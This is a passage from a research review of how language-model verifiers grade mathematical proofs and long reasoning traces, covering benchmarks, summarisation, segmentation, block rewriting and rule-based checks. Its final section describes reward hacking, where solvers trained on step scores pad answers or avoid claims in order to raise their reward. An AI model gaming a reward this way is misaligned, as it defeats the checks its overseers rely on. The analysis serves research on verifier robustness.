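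The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the Qwen PRM's percentages match a sample of 100 proofs, 18 of them sound, rather than all 200. The team may have used the other 100 to set the score threshold. If the sample was 100 proofs, the score of 37.3 comes from passing 10 of the 18 sound proofs and locating the first error in 23 of the 82 flawed ones. Even with a wide margin of error, that score is far below the *ProcessBench* result.

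### Why weak verifiers accept nearly everything

The weaker critics failed because they called almost every step correct. From the top of the table to the bottom, the share of wrong steps caught falls from 79% to 10%, while the share of correct steps passed stays high and rises slightly. Pandit and colleagues note that the critics' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a verifier needs some minimum level of that ability.

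Two of the paper's examples show errors that a weak verifier can miss. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point, then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both steps. Each step gives a plausible argument for part of its claim, so the verifier has to detect that the rest is missing.

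*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models come to accept bad proofs. Sometimes the verifier repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. Sometimes it supplies a missing argument itself and grades the proof as though the solver had included it. The second error resembles what happens in Monte Carlo labelling when the completer repairs a mistake in the solution.

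Even GPT-5 was better at detecting that a proof was flawed than at locating the error. When it graded every step, it flagged at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed proofs and passed 85.7% of the sound ones. When asked only for the first wrong step, it located that step in 62.7% of the flawed proofs.

One model's first-error F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the team took the first error from its step-by-step verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points this way, but Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly twelve. The team suspects that judging each step makes a capable model check more closely, but that a weaker model can't benefit from the added scrutiny.

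### Longer reasoning and repeated checks

A verifier can use extra computing power to reason for longer before it answers, or to check the same proof several times. Pandit and colleagues tried both, and found that longer reasoning helped a great deal. Moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 improved by about 12% relative to its low setting.

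The team had gpt-oss-20b check each proof 4 to 16 times at low reasoning effort and took a majority vote on every step, but saw no meaningful gain. They argue that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than several rushed readings.

The voting rule may matter just as much. If one check has a 30% chance of catching a particular error, a majority of nine independent checks catches it only 10% of the time, while at least one of the nine catches it 96% of the time. But accepting any single flag also means flagging more correct steps. If each check wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, nine checks together wrongly flag about 17%.

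Wang and colleagues, whose jury of models the previous section described, found this pattern on the same benchmark. Across six panels of models, majority voting caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because the models rarely flagged exactly the same ones. Pooling every step that any model flagged captured most of the benefit of using several models. Debate did better than pooling in four panels and worse in two.

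The jurors could all be runs of the same model. The best single run of gpt-oss-120b scored 69.3, and three runs that debated their findings scored 82.3. Repeated checking can therefore be worth the extra compute when a verifier misses errors at random, as long as a majority vote doesn't discard errors that only one check found.

### Checking one's own proofs

Pandit and colleagues also compared how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own proofs and one another's. GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to pass a correct step if they had written it. Gemini passed 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's.

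All three verifiers found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch, which supports the view that stronger solvers make subtler mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs. Gemini may tend to miss its own mistakes, but since GPT-5 also struggled with them, they may just have been harder to see. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that models are especially bad at checking themselves. DeepSeek-R1's much lower score on its own traces in DeltaBench is clearer evidence.

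Claude Sonnet 4 is the most relevant example for using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them, and it could not identify the errors in the stronger models' proofs.

### Is checking easier than solving?

If checking is easier than solving, a verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the solver it grades. Pandit and colleagues tested this by having each of the three solvers grade its own proofs. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the solver got right with the share on which its verdict matched the experts'. The share of matching verdicts was usually higher, which the team found encouraging.

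The comparison favours checking, however. A verifier that calls every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that the solver got right, so its two figures are equal. In general,

checking rate − solving rate = (wrong steps caught − correct steps rejected) / all steps.

A verifier's checking rate is higher than the solving rate whenever it catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. For example, if a proof has six correct steps and four wrong ones, the solving rate is 60%. A verifier that accepts all six correct steps and catches only one of the errors has a checking rate of 70%. Across the whole benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B missed 90% of the wrong steps but still agreed with the experts on 61% of all steps, while the solvers got 58% right.

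A fairer test would use the same problems for both tasks and report separately how a model treats valid and invalid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Eleven models wrote proofs for the problems and judged 91 existing proofs of them. A rejection counted only if the model's explanation agreed well enough with the experts' account of the error.

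Across eleven models, those that proved more problems were also better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.784. The correlation between problems proved and balanced F1 was only 0.214, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was the best solver, with a score of 62.1%. It did hardly better as a verifier, rejecting 63.7% of the invalid proofs for the right reasons but accepting only 53.3% of the valid ones.

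The test is harsher than ordinary use for two reasons. The team kept only proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts differed, which removed the easy cases. Also, an automatic verifier rather than a person graded the proofs that the models wrote for the solving task.

### Have newer models improved?

The 2025 scores on *Hard2Verify* mostly suggest that verification improves along with general ability and that small or older verifiers have fallen behind solvers, rather than that verifiers in general are falling behind. GPT-5 graded solutions from models of its own generation far better than GPT-4.1 did, and the Qwen PRM was based on a 2024 model.

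Newer models haven't clearly continued that improvement. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the benchmark with its original prompt and got a balanced F1 of 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8. GPT-5.4 was also grading proofs by older solvers, which should have been an advantage. Some of the remaining disagreements may concern borderline labels, so the score could be near the highest the benchmark can measure.

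With the team's own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is well below the 83.1 that Pandit and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the prompts differed, so the gap doesn't show that the newer model is worse. The new prompt told verifiers to omit criticism that wasn't specific enough, which may have led them to leave out real errors they had found. gpt-oss-120b also scored at least five points lower with this prompt than in the original study.

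Changing the prompt can affect results more than moving to a new generation of models. Naik and colleagues tested two frontier models and four smaller open ones on human-graded olympiad proofs. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs) by 27.3 points. The prompt made models reject many correct proofs.

The same study supports using smaller verifiers. Averaged over prompts and datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest gap given the difference in size. However, the smaller models were much less consistent when asked the same question three times.

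Naik and colleagues then combined twelve calls, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset, about level with the frontier models. The small model may still be less capable, since the frontier models had only one call per proof, but the result shows that a single general prompt understates how many errors a small model can find.

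#### A strong solver that accepts flawed proofs

General ability doesn't guarantee good verification. Kong and colleagues had experts label 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then tested models released up to mid-2026 as verifiers. The table compares how well each model proved undergraduate problems with how well it judged the labelled proofs. The last column gives balanced F1 when a rejection must also identify the right error.

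| Model | Undergraduate proving score | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1, right reason required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 47.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly three times as many acceptable proofs as gpt-oss-120b, yet when grading, both accepted about 62% of invalid proofs. Opus knows more mathematics, so it probably accepts so many because it checks too leniently, not because it can't detect the errors. Some small models improved with better prompts, which suggests the same explanation.

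GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting 95 valid proofs. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, nearly 90% of which contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 seldom left its own proofs incomplete, so avoiding a mistake when writing a proof is evidently a different skill from noticing it when grading one.

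Training on expert labels can make a model better at judging proofs. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker solver, on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 proofs kept out of training, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Accepting a proof only when eight separate checks all accepted it raised the score to 82.1. These scores don't measure whether the verifier gave the right reason for its verdict. The test proofs also came from the same collection as the training data, so the lead may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

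The old PRMs fell behind, but the results don't show that all verifiers are doing so, since stronger solvers are usually better at rejecting bad proofs. A verifier's strictness can matter as much as how much mathematics it knows, and a developer can't infer that strictness from its score as a solver.

### Proofs at the research frontier

Checking matters most where nobody yet knows the answer. A program can check a proof in a formal language such as Lean, but existing libraries of formal mathematics lack much of the modern field. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that translating a research result into a formal language can take experts months or years. Language models therefore write most of their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which someone has to read to check.

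First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, shows how much reading it takes to check proofs by strong models. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test of four AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on research problems with unpublished solutions. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that on seven of the ten problems, the referees rated at least one system's proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. In a third batch, released in October 2026, the organisers could give an incorrect proof a negative score, while a blank submission got zero, because checking a wrong proof takes up a mathematician's time.

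Barkallah and colleagues turned some of the second batch into a test for verifiers. They kept 16 proofs whose referees all agreed on the overall rating, 13 flawed and 3 sound. The referees had found 24 distinct errors in these proofs. To get credit for an error, a verifier had to identify the passage and explain what was wrong with it. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in a single reading, and 76% of its flags matched an error the referees had found. Rewriting each proof as self-contained parts before checking raised the share of errors found to 66%.

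Having GPT-5.5 read the original proof several times and pooling its flags found almost nothing more, unlike on the olympiad proofs. This suggests that it was missing the same errors each time, not overlooking them by chance. With only 24 errors, the 54% could easily be off by 20 points. The team also left out proofs on which the referees disagreed, and the errors in those may be harder to find. Three sound proofs are too few to show how often the verifier would reject one.

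A larger test by the same team used 109 known errors from 100 mathematics papers that were posted online and later corrected by their authors. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs, with or without the rewriting. On *Hard2Verify*, eight pooled runs of the same model missed only about 10% of the wrong steps. People wrote the research papers, so the difference shows the effect of harder mathematics and longer documents, not of a stronger AI solver. It also suggests that results on olympiad proofs poorly predict results on research papers.

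An error in a research proof may leave no visible trace in the steps that follow it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false assertion, every later step can be locally valid while the proof as a whole fails. To catch such an error, a verifier has to detect that the assertion itself is false, either from prior knowledge or by working it out.

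The standard for an acceptable proof also changes between olympiad and research problems, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a separate grading policy for each. Suppose a solver states a lemma it needs, outlines a plausible way to prove it and omits the difficult details. This is a substantial error under the olympiad policy, but under the research policy it is minor unless the verifier finds a specific reason why the outline fails. A verifier tuned to catch every gap in olympiad proofs would therefore reject research proofs that experts accept.

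Researchers already rely on models to decide whether research problems are solved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems in First Proof's second batch. For nine, a pass meant that a model verifier had accepted a proof of the full statement, and the tenth was a partial result. Two of the ten were problems that no other system in the comparison had passed. Given how many errors GPT-5.5 missed in proofs from the same batch, those two results in particular need a mathematician's check before anyone treats the problems as solved.

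## Which changes make long traces easier to grade?

Good controlled evidence supports two changes: letting the verifier reason in writing before it grades, and restating an argument as self-contained blocks. Researchers have tried both mainly on short solutions and finished proofs, not on raw reasoning traces. Summarising a trace first addresses length most directly and makes expert labelling affordable, but the main study of this method doesn't compare verdicts on summaries with verdicts on the original traces. Where steps follow fixed rules, an ordinary program can check them without a trained verifier.

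### Summarise the trace, then check the summary

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to summarize each long trace as a short, linear solution. The summary leaves out abandoned attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the solver later withdrew. The paper's verifier, also called OPV (outcome-based process verifier), then checks the summary against the problem and identifies the first wrong step, or returns −1 if it finds none.

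In the corrected algebra trace, the summary would drop x = 2 and keep x = 3 and the answer 15. This suits a developer who wants to know whether the answer depends on an error. Such a summary also leaves out most of the errors in a typical trace, since about 80% of the wrong steps in *ReasoningFlow* had no connection to the final answer.

Short summaries also made it practical to collect more than 40,000 expert annotations. The team ran its current verifier several times on each unlabelled solution and sent experts the solutions whose verdicts varied most. Suppose that of eight runs, three place the error at step 2, three place it at step 5 and two find no error. The most common verdict has a share of 0.375, which is below the second round's threshold of 0.5, so the solution goes to the experts. A fifth of each batch came from solutions with consistent verdicts, because those verdicts can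 still be wrong.

Three experts read each solution alongside a reference solution. The team kept a label only if all three judged the solution sound, or if at least two placed the error within two steps of each other. A flaw that two or three sentences could fix didn't count as an error, so this standard is more lenient than *Hard2Verify*'s.

The last stage of training used reinforcement learning. If ℓ* is the position of the true first error and ℓ is the position that the verifier names, the reward is

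R = −1 if the verifier calls a flawed solution sound or a sound one flawed, and

R = λ^|ℓ − ℓ*| otherwise, with λ between 0 and 1.

Take λ = 0.5 and an error at step 3:

| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error at step 3 | 1 |
| Error at step 4 | 0.5 |
| Error at step 6 | 0.125 |
| No error | −1 |

Partial credit helps training on hard cases, where a verifier would otherwise almost never earn a reward, but it also makes the verifier slightly lenient. Let q be the probability that a solution is flawed, and E the expected credit for locating the error if it is. Reporting an error has a higher expected reward than accepting the solution only when q > 2/(3 + E). A verifier that can pinpoint the error should therefore report it once q passes one half, while one that cannot locate it at all should wait until q passes two thirds.

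The team tested OPV on OPV-Bench, a set of about 2,200 expert-labelled solutions held out of training. OPV had an F1 of 83.1 for detecting whether a solution contained any error, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model. When the verifiers also had to identify the exact step, OPV scored 74.7 and Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 67.3. Each verdict was the majority of eight checks, made without a reference solution.

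This F1 combines precision and recall for sound solutions, unlike the first-error F1 used elsewhere. Sound solutions make up about half of the benchmark, so a verifier that accepted every solution would score about 67.5. Qwen3-Max-Preview's exact-step score is no better than that. The results by subject level are clearer. OPV caught about 85% of the flawed solutions and passed 81% of the sound ones, while Qwen3-Max-Preview caught about 72% and passed 79%.

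OPV's lead disappears on *ProcessBench*, where its exact-step score was 76.8, behind Qwen3-Max-Preview at 79.9 and gpt-oss-120b at 80.3. Wu and colleagues argue that the benchmark is saturated. That is fair for detecting whether an error exists, where most reasoning models scored above 90, but the exact-step scores still leave room for improvement. OPV probably did better on its own benchmark because it was trained on the same annotation rules and summary style.

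The OPV-Bench comparison doesn't measure the benefit of summarising either, because every verifier in it read the summaries. The summaries average about seven steps, so no verifier had to grade a long text.

#### Can a summary hide an error?

A summary can correct an error as well as remove one. The summarising prompt labels the solver's text a "standard solution", which suggests that it is right. The summariser must produce a result with no logical gaps without adding anything new, but it can't do both when the solver's argument has a gap.

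In the face-mask problem, a summariser could easily turn "there are 2 days in a day" into "over two days, he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks". Since the answer is right, removing the false claim would leave no error for the verifier to detect. If the summary instead omits a step that the argument needs, the verifier rejects a sound trace.

Wu and colleagues found cases of the second kind. They ran OPV on 674,000 mathematics examples from a public training set whose makers had checked only the final answers. It flagged the 53,700 examples in which at least six of eight checks reported an error. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged examples and upheld 44. Two of the six false alarms came from summaries that had introduced a gap. The summaries in this run were the solver's own closing explanations, because re-summarising every example would have taken too many resources.

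The review covered only flagged examples, so it can't show how often a summary hides an error. A direct test would be to plant errors in long traces and count how many still appear in the summaries.

Summarising adds one model pass over each trace and then saves reading time on every later check. Repeated checking takes far more compute. According to the paper's abstract, OPV raised a 32-billion-parameter solver from 55.2% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME competition. The higher score required 64 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution, or 4,096 checks in total for each problem. A majority vote over the 64 answers, with no verifier, scored only 6.7 points lower.

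### Cut the solution into better segments

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the whole solution but changed where its steps begin and end. They trained the solver to mark the boundaries itself, so that each segment serves one purpose, such as setting up an equation or doing a calculation. When these boundaries replaced blank lines, a 7-billion-parameter solver averaged 6.8 steps per solution instead of 9.9, and its accuracy on MATH problems stayed at 73.3%.

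The labels came from 16 Monte Carlo continuations per segment. One version of the method divides the success rate after a segment by the rate before it and accepts the segment if the ratio exceeds a threshold, for example 0.8. At that threshold, a segment that lowers the rate from 60% to 55% passes, but one that lowers it to 30% fails. Comparing the two rates is fairer to correct steps in hard problems than using the later rate alone.

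But the ratio is noisy. Suppose a harmless segment leaves the true success rate at 50%. With 16 continuations before it and 16 after, the ratio is still 0.8 or lower about 28% of the time by chance. The ratio also misses errors that the completer nearly always repairs, because they hardly change the success rate.

StepWiser, a judge model, writes an analysis of each segment before giving its verdict, and is trained with reinforcement learning to match the segment's label. The best 7-billion-parameter version had an average first-error F1 of 61.9 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 39.7 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same kind of label. Both graded the same kind of segment, so the difference comes from the judge rather than the segmentation.

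In an ablation on the ratio labels, the full method scored 60.5. The score fell to 47.9 without written reasoning, and also to 47.9 when the team didn't balance the numbers of good and bad segments in the training data. Unbalanced training led the judge to accept nearly everything.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that a judge learns much more from step labels than from final answers, since an earlier verifier trained only on outcomes scored 43.9. The later TIPS verifiers weaken that conclusion, because they were also trained only on outcomes and scored well above StepWiser. They used newer base models, so the base model may matter more than the type of label.

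Generating the labels took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, and training the judge took another five. The team didn't test reasoning models, but it found that their traces contain more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each when split at blank lines. It expects segmentation to help most on these traces, which is plausible because 30 tokens seldom hold a complete inference. But long, self-correcting traces also worsen the problems with Monte Carlo labels described earlier.

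StepWiser can also keep errors out of a trace. The judge reads each segment as the solver writes it, and the solver discards a rejected segment and tries again, up to five times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on MATH problems from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.7% when the judge was a classifier. The solver discarded about 295 tokens for every 653 it kept, and the judge generated more tokens on top of that.

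### Train on the long trace and the tidy response together

Earlier PRMs had learned from tidy solutions, and Zou and colleagues found them less suited to the long traces that come before. ReasonFlux-PRM, the team's own verifier, learned from about 10,000 examples containing both. The training score for each step of the long trace combines three parts:

- how similar the step is to the matching step in the final response
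- how sound the step's logic is, according to GPT-4o
- how closely the step follows from the one before it, measured by similarity of text.

Another score covers the overall strategy. GPT-4o extracts an outline of the approach, a second model repeatedly tries to solve the problem by following it, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed.

Comparing the trace with the final response gives abandoned attempts a low score without anyone labelling them, but it also gives a high score to any error that the solver carries into its final response. The formula that combines the scores for similarity, logic and continuity gives the most weight to the highest. A false step that scores 0.9 for similarity, 0.1 for logic and 0.5 for continuity gets a combined score of about 0.60. A sound step that the final response leaves out gets the same combined score if it has 0.1 for similarity, 0.9 for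 logic and 0.5 for continuity.

Zou and colleagues evaluate the verifier mainly by how well the solvers it helps produce perform. In the data-selection experiment described earlier, the model trained on ReasonFlux-PRM's choices correctly answered 84.8% of MATH problems and 47.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Both scores were about seven points higher than those of the model trained on the best choices of the much larger Qwen PRM.

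The competition results are less certain. The paper reports 40.0% on AIME 2024 alongside the 84.8% on MATH, but no single weight on the strategy score gives both in its ablation. A weight of 0.8 gives 40.0% on AIME and 83.6% on MATH, while a weight of 1.0 gives 33.3% and 84.8%. The main result may therefore combine the best scores from two settings.

A verifier can choose good training examples without being able to find particular errors, and ReasonFlux-PRM scored low when Pandit and colleagues independently tested it on *Hard2Verify*. That benchmark contains finished proofs, whereas Zou and colleagues designed the verifier for long traces, so it could still perform better on those. But the result suggests that training on long traces hasn't enabled the verifier to detect subtle mathematical errors.

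### Let the verifier write a long check

The verifiers in *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reason at length about every step before grading it. To train them, the team used QwQ-32B-Preview to check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of these checks. All 1,000 were under a length limit and matched the human label on every step graded.

Those checks contain about 8,000 step labels, while an ordinary PRM trained by the same team used 712,000. The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, still beat ordinary PRMs on *ProcessBench* by up to eight F1 points. Although ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, it also beat a PRM trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on a subset of GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5% on programming problems. Fine-tuning the largest version took 4.5 hours on a single A100.

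A small number of labels was enough because the base models could already reason. Before training, they often tried to solve the problem themselves, got stuck in loops or never gave a readable verdict, and changing a few words of the prompt could move F1 by three or four points. The smallest model gained more than 70 points from training, probably more because it learned to finish its checks in the right format than because it got better at mathematics.

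In *STEPWISER*, by contrast, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model on filtered written checks, and it scored 23.1 on *ProcessBench*, slightly below the 24.1 of a plain classifier. They conclude that a fixed set of examples isn't enough and that the judge needs reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, because ThinkPRM started from models that had already learned to reason at length. A small set of checks can direct an ability that a model already has, but may not create it.

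Writing out a check takes many tokens, whereas an ordinary PRM scores steps without generating text. ThinkPRM's checks mostly ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens on olympiad-level solutions, which average about nine steps. At 3,000 tokens for nine steps, checking one of the 154-step AIME traces described earlier would take about 51,000 tokens, roughly four times the length of the trace itself. Choosing among 64 such traces would take about 3.3 million tokens per problem.

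Longer checks aren't always more accurate. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Training reduced the overlong checks. With equal token budgets, the trained verifier, ThinkPRM, beat the untrained judge by 7.2 points on part of *ProcessBench*.

A long check gives the verifier time to work through a difficult step, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps. The filter on the training checks also favours short solutions, as did a similar filter in the 14-subject study by Lee and colleagues.

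### Restate the argument in separate blocks

Barkallah and colleagues use a method called pseudo-formalization, in which a language model rewrites a proof as a set of blocks. Each block contains its own premises, conclusion and proof, written in ordinary mathematical language. A block may use another block's conclusion, as long as the dependencies aren't circular.

The verifier checks each block in a separate call. It assumes that any conclusions the block uses from other blocks are correct, since other calls check those. Another call, the calibrator, then reviews all the reported problems, decides which are real errors and locates them in the original proof. The whole procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

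In one of the paper's examples, a proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the solver shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. It later treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S have the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. A reader could miss the error in the original proof because the two passages are far apart. The rewritten block puts the earlier conclusion next to the argument that misuses it.

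Separate blocks also limit how much a verifier has to read at once. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if every block is short and draws on only a few levels of shared assumptions, the text needed for one check stays below a fixed limit, however long the proof is. The result assumes that someone can write the proof in this form. On *Hard2Verify*, at least, the text per check didn't grow with proof length.

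#### Recall and precision

With eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini, the block method and an ordinary critic each found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, but the block method raised 28% fewer false flags per proof. When judging whether a proof had any errors, the block method caught more of the flawed proofs but wasn't consistently more precise.

The block method had a clearer advantage on ArxivMathGradingBench, the set of corrected research papers. It found more errors at every number of runs and raised fewer flags that matched no known error, though both methods missed many errors. Precision was low for both, but the benchmark gives only a lower bound on it, because an unmatched flag may point to a real error that the paper's author never disclosed.

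The ablations on *Hard2Verify* show which parts matter:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the blocks with the original proof | Slightly worse than the full method, at about a quarter less cost |
| Blocks written, but graded together in one call | Worse than the full method, better than the ordinary critic |
| No calibrator to re-examine complaints | Worse than the ordinary critic |
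| One call for each original step, with the whole proof in view | Fewer false flags, but it took six runs, about 56 calls, to match the recall of one ordinary reading |
| One call for each original step, with no other steps in view | Worse in both recall and precision than the version with the whole proof |

The rewriting helps even when a single call grades all the blocks, so making many small calls doesn't explain the gain. Rewriting probably helps because it makes hidden premises explicit. The calibrator is essential because false alarms add up here too. With about ten blocks per proof, eight runs make 80 checks, and without a calibrator any one of them could reject a sound proof.

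#### Cost and remaining risks

A single run on a ten-block proof takes about 22 calls: one to rewrite the proof, ten to compare the blocks with the original, ten to check them and one to calibrate. An ordinary critic needs one call. On the First Proof research problems, the team saved money by rewriting each proof once and reusing the blocks, and pooling several runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%.

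When rewriting, as when summarizing, the model may repair the argument or change its claims. The prompt forbids repairs, and blocks that prove unfaithful when compared with the original are sent back for another attempt. OPV has no comparable safeguard, although one would be easy to add. A block can also be valid but prove the wrong thing, so for the First Proof problems the team added a check that the proof's theorem matched the question.

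The experiments cover finished proofs and papers, not traces with abandoned attempts. Before anyone could divide a raw trace into blocks, a model would have to identify which attempt the answer depends on. OPV uses its summariser for this.

### Use rules where the steps allow it

A program can grade some steps by applying the rule that determines whether they are correct, so those steps need no learned grader. Reviews of medical evidence contain many such steps. Suppose a model reviews a trial in which 12 of 100 patients on a drug had a stroke, compared with 20 of 100 on a placebo. It writes that the drug reduced the risk by 40%, that the reduction is statistically significant and that the certainty of the evidence is high.

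A program can confirm the first claim, since 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. It can reject the second because the ratio's 95% confidence interval, about 0.31 to 1.16, includes 1, the value for no effect. It can check the third against GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, in which evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and drops a level for each serious concern. If the model has recorded serious imprecision but still rates the evidence "high", the program can flag the contradiction.

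Rule-based checks are as reliable at step 200 as at step 1. They also leave fewer steps for the verifier to grade, so it has fewer chances to reject a sound trace. If a verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, a sound 200-step trace passes about 2% of the time. If a program first settles 150 of those steps without error, the verifier grades only 50, and the trace passes about 36% of the time.

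Rule-based checks require the solver to write its steps in a form that a program can read, and they cover only part of the reasoning. In a medical review, a program can recompute a ratio, but it can't easily check whether the model took the numbers from the right group of patients. The model also has to judge whether a concern about bias is "serious", and a wrong judgement early in the review can pass every later rule.

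The table sets out which part of the length problem each approach addresses.

| Approach | Part of the length problem it addresses | Main cost | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary first (OPV) | Abandoned attempts, repetition and the amount of text to read | A summary of every trace, and expert labels for training | Errors that the summary repairs |
| Better segments (StepWiser) | Steps too small to judge, and too many of them | Monte Carlo labels for every segment | Errors that the completer repairs |
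| Training on whole traces (ReasonFlux-PRM) | The difference in style between long traces and tidy solutions | GPT-4o scores for the training traces | Errors that the final response repeats |
| Long written checks (ThinkPRM) | Difficult steps, but not the number of steps | Thousands of tokens per solution | Errors that the model can't see even with more time |
| Self-contained blocks (pseudo-formalization) | Premises and conclusions that stand far apart | About 22 calls per run for a ten-block proof | Changes made in rewriting, and errors that need specialist knowledge |
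| Rule checks | False alarms that add up over many routine steps | Writing the rules and structuring the steps | Wrong inputs and matters of judgement |

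## Do step scores stay reliable when a model is trained to raise them?

In the published experiments, solvers trained on step scores alone eventually learned to earn high scores without solving the problems. This happened almost immediately when training summed the scores and later when it used the lowest score. Adding a reward based on checked answers gave better protection, although one run that used both kinds of reward still collapsed. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from solvers with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

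### Why test accuracy doesn't settle the question

A benchmark tests a verifier on solutions collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the solver writes new solutions, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write whatever earned the most. If the verifier overrates some kind of step, the solver will write more steps of that kind. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up but the quality it was supposed to measure doesn't.

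A flaw too rare to affect a test score can still dominate training. Many training methods balance reward against staying close to the original solver. At the best balance, the trained solver writes a solution y with probability proportional to

π_0(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π_0(y) is the original solver's probability of writing y, r(y) is the reward, and β is the weight on staying close. Suppose that one solution in 1,000 contains a trick that the verifier scores 0.9, while all the others score 0.4. A test set the size of *ProcessBench* would contain about three such solutions. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the trick by e^10, or about 22,000, and 96% of the trained solver's solutions contain it.

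### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it:

G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n.

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, every extra step with a positive score raises it. The table shows this with invented scores for the earlier algebra problem. A harmless line is a step such as "Let us restate what the problem asks", which the verifier scores 0.95.

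| Response | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | five at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Flawed solution (x = 2) | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Flawed solution plus ten harmless lines | as above, then ten at 0.95 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| One harmless line and no solution | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the padded flawed solution gets more than twice the reward of the sound one. Using the minimum score instead removes the gain from padding, because the reward still depends on the worst step. But the response in the last row gets the highest reward under the minimum, since it makes no mathematical claim and therefore contains no bad step.

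Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose the minimum as the training reward. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score, and later steps get zero. In practice, the team replaces each score r_i with

r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / (e^(−r_1/T) + … + e^(−r_n/T))

and then adds the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the ten harmless lines raise the flawed solution's total only from 0.127 to 0.128.

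As in Best-of-N, using the minimum step score penalises a trace for an error even if the solver later corrects it. In training, the correcting step also gets no reward, so this reward trains the solver to avoid errors but not to correct them.

### What happened when solvers trained on step scores

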